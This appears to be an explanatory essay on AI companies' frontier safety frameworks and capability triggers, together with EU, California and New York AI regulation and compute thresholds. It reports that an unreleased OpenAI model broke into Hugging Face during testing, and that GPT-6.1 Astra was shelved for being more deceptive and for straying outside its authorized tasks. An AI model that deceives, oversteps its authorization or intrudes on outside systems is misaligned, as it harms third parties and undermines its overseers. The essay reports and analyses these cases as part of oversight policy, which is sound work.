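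Holden Karnofsky, who had run a large charitable funder, wrote the best-known account of the AI version, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organization. These policies are called *frontier safety frameworks*, and the level of ability at which one requires action is called a *capability threshold*.

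### How early the trigger has to fire

If a flood barrier takes thirty years to build and the sea rises one centimeter a year, planners have to decide to build it while the water is still thirty centimeters below the dangerous level. AI ability grows by doubling, so its warning threshold has to be set at a fraction of the dangerous level rather than a fixed amount below it.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do hacking jobs that take an expert 200 hours. The developer tests its best model every three months, and the safeguards take nine months to build. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the trigger at one test. The developer then learns three months later that the model has passed it, and needs nine more months to act. Write R for the review interval, L for the lead time of the safeguards and T for the doubling time. The trigger must be no higher than

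dangerous level × 2^(−(R + L)/T).

With a doubling time T of 3.6 months, growth over twelve months is tenfold, so the trigger must be about 20 hours, a tenth of the dangerous level of 200. A model just below 20 hours in January would be at about 35 hours in April, when the next test shows it has passed the trigger, and at 200 hours the following January, when the safeguards become ready. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger can be about 60 hours, a little under a third of the dangerous level.

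| Arrangement | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 3.6 months | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 9 months | 10% of the dangerous level | 30% |
| Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 9 months | 6% | 23% |
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards nearly finished in advance and ready in 1 month | 46% | 67% |
| Tests every 3 months, development stops until the safeguards are ready | 56% | 74% |

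The last row shows why a promise to pause matters. A developer that stops improving its models when the trigger fires needs a margin only for the growth between tests. Without that promise, it has to start work on its safeguards almost a year ahead or keep them nearly finished.

Underestimating how fast a model's ability grows does more harm than overestimating it. If the developer expects ability to double every seven months and sets the trigger at 30 percent of the dangerous level, but ability doubles every 3.6 months, the model can become dangerous almost six months before the safeguards are ready. By the time they are ready, the model will be at about three times the dangerous level. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, it finishes the safeguards about a year early and has wasted some money.

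Measurement error makes a wider margin necessary. METR's tests can be off by a factor of two, and a developer whose tests are as uncertain should halve the trigger again, to a twentieth of the dangerous level. While its readings lie between half and twice the trigger, the developer cannot be sure whether the model has crossed it, and at the current pace ability takes about seven months to move through that range.

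### Anthropic's first versions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. Level 3 would apply once a model could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and its safeguards included filters on such requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

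In this version, Anthropic planned to test models at least every three months, with tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 12 × ln 6 / ln 9 months, or just under ten. That would be enough time for three-monthly tests and safeguards that take six or seven months.

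In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) records what a review found after the first year. The latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between tests to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. Better tests justify some delay, but a longer interval needs a wider margin, and Anthropic had just found that in one area it could not establish the original margin with confidence.

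Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model was below the threshold for weapons, though it could not show that the model was above it either. In February 2026, the company called this a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

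This first trigger still did some good. To meet the level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy, thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy. Building strong filters takes work from many teams with other priorities, and a published goal gave them a common reason to cooperate.

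The security half of the standard was less clear. According to Karnofsky, some employees believed it required that even engineers with authorized access be unable to steal a model, while others thought it required less. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated the safeguards. The change may have been a sensible clarification, but it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

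### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that crossing was getting hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement to give that explanation.

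The same version ended the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it will put in place whatever its rivals do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The first list includes keeping the level 3 safeguards, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is only on the second.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, which made them a weak basis for persuading other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. A company acting alone might also be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. RAND has written that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic also argued that a careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe,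 because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. His main complaint about the old policy is that it put heavy pressure on the staff who assessed the models to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold. Declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He does not think the staff made unreasonable decisions. He also says the level 4 goals were so far out of reach that they stopped motivating people, whereas the level 3 goals had been hard but possible. He preferred to change the policy early because abandoning it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other developers.

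His point about pressure is the most persuasive of these arguments, and it applies to any trigger whose burden falls on the people who judge whether it has been met. It also supports giving that judgment to someone else, which version 3.0 did only to a small extent.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second version also allowed this when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they expect dropping the promise to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies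 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

Both versions of Anthropic's policy depend on what rivals do. The old one began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others did not match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic raises if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can check what rivals are doing, as is usually the case with security and internal testing, the starting point determines which safeguards Anthropic uses.

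Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions. The escape clause weakens the charge, but Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organizers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their signatures are poor evidence about any single clause.

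### Goals with grades, and reports with no consequence

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026, for example, it set a 1 January 2027 deadline for finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. By early April it had also met a goal to launch research projects on unusually strong security, though launching a project is much easier than finishing one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a later goal, to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

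The roadmap works more like a rolling plan than a trigger. Its goals are tied to dates, not to how dangerous models have become, and Anthropic can revise them along the way. The dates make progress easy to check, but if a dangerous ability appears in March, a goal set for the following January stays there unless someone at the company moves it up.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The interval is close to the current doubling time, so a report can describe models whose successors are already in use. Version 3.3 of the policy refined how Anthropic updates its assessments between reports. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real gain, since no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. However, Anthropic can still proceed after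 concluding in a report that the risk is too high. In February it required outside review only for very capable models with heavily edited reports. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request a review.

The remaining thresholds are still hard to judge. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), sets one for automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In the policy's example, doubling would turn a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute into an 81-fold gain.

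METR's current doubling time is about half its long-run figure, which looks like twice the speed, but that alone does not meet Anthropic's test. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and it considers general abilities instead of task time horizons. Careful people could disagree about whether the same charts show that the trigger has been met.

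### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, defines critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level, and said that the company would test more often and speed up its safeguards.

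| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that resists control |
| Early warning | Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | Tests of major new models | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |
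| Action at a threshold | The company's own plan, with stricter measures as advice to the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Protection against theft, and a written safety case before general release |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may pause but has not promised to | No release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
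| If rivals do less | Anthropic's stricter measures depend on rivals adopting them | OpenAI may lower its requirements, after saying so publicly | Google notes that protection by one company achieves less |

Of the three companies' alerts, Google DeepMind's are closest to the warning margin in the worked example, but the company does not publish a doubling time or lead time that would let outsiders check whether an alert comes early enough. OpenAI retained the firmest written promise to stop. At all three companies, both the staff who run the tests and the executives who make the decisions work for the developer.

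The companies also watch for different dangers, and a trigger protects only against those a company chose to measure. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February version removed a reference to cyber operations without explanation. Half a year later, the danger of hacking set off OpenAI's trigger.

### Astra and the Critical rating

In early August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its next flagship model, Astra, after early evidence that it might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had rated no earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. A Critical rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within days of confirming the rating, about a month after the pause,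 as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

The trigger changed what OpenAI did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token a model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. A training run that would otherwise take 100 days would need about 20 more days or a fifth more chips.

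But the warning came late, because OpenAI found the evidence in a model it had already built, and safeguards during development are most useful if they are in place before the model has the dangerous capability. The month between the pause and the release is about a quarter of a doubling time, so OpenAI effectively had a warning margin of about 1.2, far below the factor of ten in the worked example. It managed with so little warning because much of the monitoring was ready quickly and because OpenAI itself decided what would count as enough.

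A second incident showed that a trigger can fail through an honest mistake. During testing that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the break-in as separate from the evidence about Astra. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the new monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that switch on only above an estimated level of ability fail when the estimate is too low. Monitoring every model avoids the problem, but the overhead, at 20 percent, is still high.

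On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Most of the text dated from December 2023, and the company said it no longer suited the systems under development. The 2025 version had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model, and Anthropic had left its level 4 largely blank, so both companies had postponed the hardest part of their commitments until a model came close to requiring it.

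### Releases and training runs held back without a threshold

AI companies have also held models back when no published threshold required it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The clearest case in 2026 is OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety lead, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Astra failed a minimum standard of behavior, whereas a model reaches the High and Critical levels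 by being too capable.

Withholding GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI little, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed only weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. When a leading model stays ahead for about two months, a developer can skip one release and recover the lost sales with the next. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Stopping work on the next model is more expensive. Anthropic announced a small step of this kind on 30 November. It has delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay in January if safety and security have not improved enough. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken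 a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

Anthropic therefore paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. This supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic might still stop without the obligation, and version 3.1 of the policy explicitly leaves it free to. The pause also weakens the argument that no developer can viably stop alone, at least for six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

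Six weeks is short compared with the time safeguards take, and at the current pace it is less than half a doubling time. The delay also has a review date but no published condition for ending it, so outsiders will not be able to tell in January whether Anthropic met its own standard.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive made a bigger promise with even less detail. He believes that AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment in form, but it has no measure, threshold or date for checking, and the person who made the promise also decides whether its condition has been met.

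Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Fourteen days is about an eighth of a doubling time, and 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of one. Even the longer period is shorter than the lead time of most safeguards, but it would give testers time to examine a model before it is used to build its successor.

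Anthropic and OpenAI now both want thresholds that apply to all developers. Amodei asked the government to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day. A common rule would address the worry about rivals, which no company's own framework can. Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind such statements, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example leads others to race for more capable AI as well as better safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low to make the trade worthwhile.

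### When the rule changes as the threshold gets near

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules when a threshold was close. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before announcing that it had met the standard, and replaced its research threshold two weeks after reporting that it could hardly rule out having reached it. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its rules while it was deciding whether to classify Astra as Critical.

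This pattern can arise without bad faith, because developers learn most about a threshold once they have a model that nearly reaches it. They find out that a test is too easy or a safeguard impossible just when a change is most convenient. The direction of a change is more informative than its timing. OpenAI added monitoring while it was rewriting its framework. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in February but weakened what it had promised for later models.

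A voluntary framework has almost no commitment horizon, because the company that wrote it can change it at any time. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of the later changes were clarifications or added oversight. A company could make its commitments more binding by agreeing to a notice period before any change that loosens them. The period would have to be at least as long as the review interval plus the lead time of the safeguards, a total of twelve months in the worked example. With a shorter period, the company could see the warning and loosen the rule before the dangerous ability arrived.

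Karnofsky's objection to binding promises applies here too, since a company might have to spend a year on safeguards it had come to consider useless. A notice period therefore needs an exception that someone outside the company can grant, and Anthropic's trust might be able to do so. With twelve months' notice, the February 2026 rewrite would not yet be in force. Stricter rules would need no notice, so OpenAI could still have extended its monitoring to Astra in August.

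## How regulators set dates, thresholds and reviews

An AI company can loosen its own safety framework when a model nears a threshold, but not a law. Lawmakers cannot change laws quickly, and they have to write them years before seeing how they work. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the last of the Act's main duties will start in August 2028.

### Why an AI law takes years

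The final version of the EU's AI Act appeared in July 2024, 39 months after the European Commission proposed it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both had to agree on the text. ChatGPT came out during that time, and the two bodies added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

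Technical standards have taken even longer. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but the Act doesn't specify the level or how to test for it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply those details. A company that follows their official standards is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to interpret the requirement itself and defend that interpretation to a regulator.

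The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, so the committees began work on rules that lawmakers were still changing. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest are still in development.

Companies also need time to test their systems and write documentation, and some need an outside assessor whom a national authority must first approve. The original timetable would have given them sixteen months between the standards and the start of the high-risk duties in August 2026, but the duties were due to start before any of the standards existed.

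### Ways to keep a law current

Phased start dates let the simple rules take effect while companies prepare for the harder ones. The AI Act's first bans applied six months after it entered into force, its duties for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most other rules after two years.

Lawmakers can also exempt products already on sale. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption works like a trigger, except that the seller controls whether the condition is met. A company could release its applicant-screening software in November 2027 and keep the exemption by avoiding major updates, although AI is changing so fast that the product would probably soon lose its customers. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

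A review clause requires someone to review a rule again by a set date. The Commission must check the Act's list of banned practices every year, and in 2026 lawmakers added systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Because the new bans didn't have to wait for a standard, they could take effect on 2 December, less than five months after the amendment was signed.

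An expiry date is stronger, because the rule ends unless lawmakers renew it. But renewal can become routine. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Lawmakers can also let an agency change details without a new law. The European Commission may adjust parts of the AI Act by "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, so the expiry date serves mainly as a review date.

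Finally, a law can make companies update the rules themselves. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The state does not have to rewrite its rules when the risks change, but companies decide most of what the frameworks contain.

### How a trigger became a fixed date

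On 19 November 2025, after both standards deadlines had passed, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after it decided that the standards and other support were ready. The duties would start by a fixed date even if it never made that decision.

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as applicant screening | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
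| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates and dropped the trigger. The European Parliament (2026) approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed them, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

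The trigger could never have protected companies from late standards. If the Commission declared the support ready in month R, the duties for applicant screening would have started at the earlier of

R + 6 months and 2 December 2027.

Late standards would therefore have left companies with the same December date they have now. The trigger could only have brought the duties forward, so it protected job applicants and other members of the public from an unnecessarily long delay. They probably lost little when it was removed, because it would have made a difference only if the Commission had declared the support ready before June 2027, and by October 2026 only one standard was out.

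Companies gained a date they can plan around. The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence*, stressed that lawmakers had agreed on a "fixed timeline". A company drawing up its 2027 budget in October 2026 knew it could leave much of the compliance work until the second half of 2027. Under the trigger, it might have had only six months' notice, which is too little if the work takes nine. National authorities, which have to hire staff to enforce the rules, also benefit from a known date.

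Lawmakers also had reasons to distrust the trigger. The Commission would have judged whether the support was adequate, so a date that Parliament and the Council normally set would have depended on the Commission's opinion. A trigger that did protect companies, by postponing the duties for as long as standards were missing, would have been worse, because companies have experts on the standards committees and would have had a reason to work slowly.

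The case for the trigger is that the new date, like the old one, assumes the standards will be ready in time. If they are still missing in late 2027, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to move the date again. The amending law tells the Commission to have the support in place "in due time" but sets no consequence if it does not. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change.

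Moving a date once also makes the next date less credible. Suppose that preparing before the standards arrive costs a company an extra €100,000 in work it will have to redo, while being unprepared when the duties start costs €1 million in lost sales. The company should prepare unless it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 90 percent. In 2026 the companies that prepared on time wasted the €100,000 and those that bet on a delay saved it, so more companies will bet on a delay in 2027.

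### Compute thresholds as triggers

Lawmakers have to decide which general-purpose models need special rules before they know what those models can do. Both the EU and US states chose the amount of computing used in training as the trigger. This measure is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, each a single calculation such as a multiplication. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26. Ten thousand chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and the two states' threshold in about 231 days.

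California counts the first training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, toward its compute threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This is sensible because developers have moved much of their effort into the later stages of training.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed computing threshold because models need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Epoch's researchers put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year in their central estimate. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 1.2 × 10^25 by early December 2026. At threefold a year, it would need 2.8 × 10^25. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed number will miss powerful new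 models while still catching older and less efficient ones, but it assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At sixfold a year, efficiency doubles in under five months, which would make the problem more urgent than the foundation expected.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that other major developers would probably pass that level soon. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the data on 4 December 2026. The totals include later training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),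 so they are close to what California counts.

Anthropic is probably still covered by SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the law's computing threshold, and a reply to backslashN argued that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. But the duty to publish a safety report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold, so many of the Claude models released in 2026 may not have required one. A rival with equally good algorithms and no very large model would not be covered at all. backslashN also concluded that plans for international agreements are in trouble if they rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need only small ones.

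### Should the number go up or down?

Whether a threshold for training compute should rise or fall over time depends on what lawmakers want it to do. If it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Covering only the few leading developers requires raising it as their training runs grow, so one fixed number cannot serve both purposes for long.

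David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, defended the second purpose when he criticized a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says the cutoff is about 100 times below what the leading models used and would burden small developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the claim about the 100-fold gap, because if most of Anthropic's models used less than 10^26 operations, the cutoff is less than ten times below them.

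The concern about small developers is reasonable, and a law can address it separately from the compute threshold. SB 53 puts its main duties only on developers that exceed 10^26 operations and also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California could lower the compute threshold and keep the revenue threshold, which would affect few startups. However, a revenue test can miss a company that builds a dangerous model before it earns much. Carnegie gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a company whose models fell below the compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

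### How each law changes its number

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. An adopted change takes three to six months to take effect. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 in that time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is harmless. These exceptions matter more than the threshold because they let officials correct individual mistakes without waiting for a delegated act.

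California's process is slower. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions still fit, but it cannot change them itself. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill described the reports as guidance for the Legislature. If the department recommends a lower computing threshold in January 2027 and lawmakers pass an ordinary bill that year, the change takes effect in January 2028. By then the computing needed for a given ability will have fallen about sixfold since the report, or about 36-fold if lawmakers take a year longer. New York also set its threshold in statute.

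In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier might become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Lawmakers could have gone further and put a schedule in the law, much as tax codes raise income brackets with inflation. Suppose the threshold fell to a third of its previous value every year unless the department objected. If true progress were sixfold a year, the threshold would be off by a factor of four after two years, compared with 36 for a fixed threshold. The schedule might also lower the threshold too fast, but the department would have to act only when the schedule was wrong.

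### Measuring something other than compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data.

Kaplan objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The index results came from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may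 bring its own alignment risks.

Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI contributes to building new AI with reviews by independent evaluators who have access to the developer's internal work. These measures are better for a company's internal decisions, but they create a timing problem for a law, because nobody can test a finished model before it exists. Regulators will probably have to keep a compute threshold as an inexpensive first filter for choosing whom to test, then use the tests to decide what happens next.

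### Clocks for companies

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the choice behind California's SB 53 as an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California chose to require information first and use it to write better laws later. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers signed in 2025, explains how to meet the AI Act's duties.

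| Time allowed | What the company must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Warn an authority about an incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California |
| 72 hours | Report a critical safety incident | New York |
| 2 to 15 days | Send a first report on a serious incident, fastest for damage to critical infrastructure | EU code |
| 15 days | Report any other critical safety incident | California |
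| 30 days | Publish and justify a material change to its safety framework | California |
| 3 months | Summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | California |
| 6 months | Update the report on its most capable models | EU code |
| 12 months | Review its safety framework | California, New York, EU code |
| 12 months, from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit | Illinois |

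SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start in January 2027. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

The shortest deadlines apply only after an incident, so whether they apply depends on the definition of an incident. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt, so the break-in probably did not trigger California's deadline unless another part of the definition applied. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

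The yearly review of frameworks has little effect on how often a company like Anthropic updates its policy, since it already does so several times a year. The 30-day rule has more effect, because a company that weakens its framework has to explain why publicly. But a company could still loosen a safeguard, release a model under the weaker framework and publish its reasons four weeks later.

Audits address a weakness in California's law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying it "does a little, not enough."

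Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit will mostly examine models that newer ones have replaced, but the auditor can still check whether the company ran its tests on time and followed its own rules, and those habits last longer than any model. The bigger drawback is that the requirement starts only in 2028.

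### The ten-year bar

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems.

Supporters pointed to the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. They argued that because a developer sells the same model everywhere, the strictest state would in effect write the rules for the whole country, and that small companies would struggle most with 50 sets of requirements. They also feared that rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. A long term also made some sense because companies sign contracts for data centers and power that run for ten or twenty years, and a bar of one or two years would only have encouraged states to pass laws that took effect when it ended.

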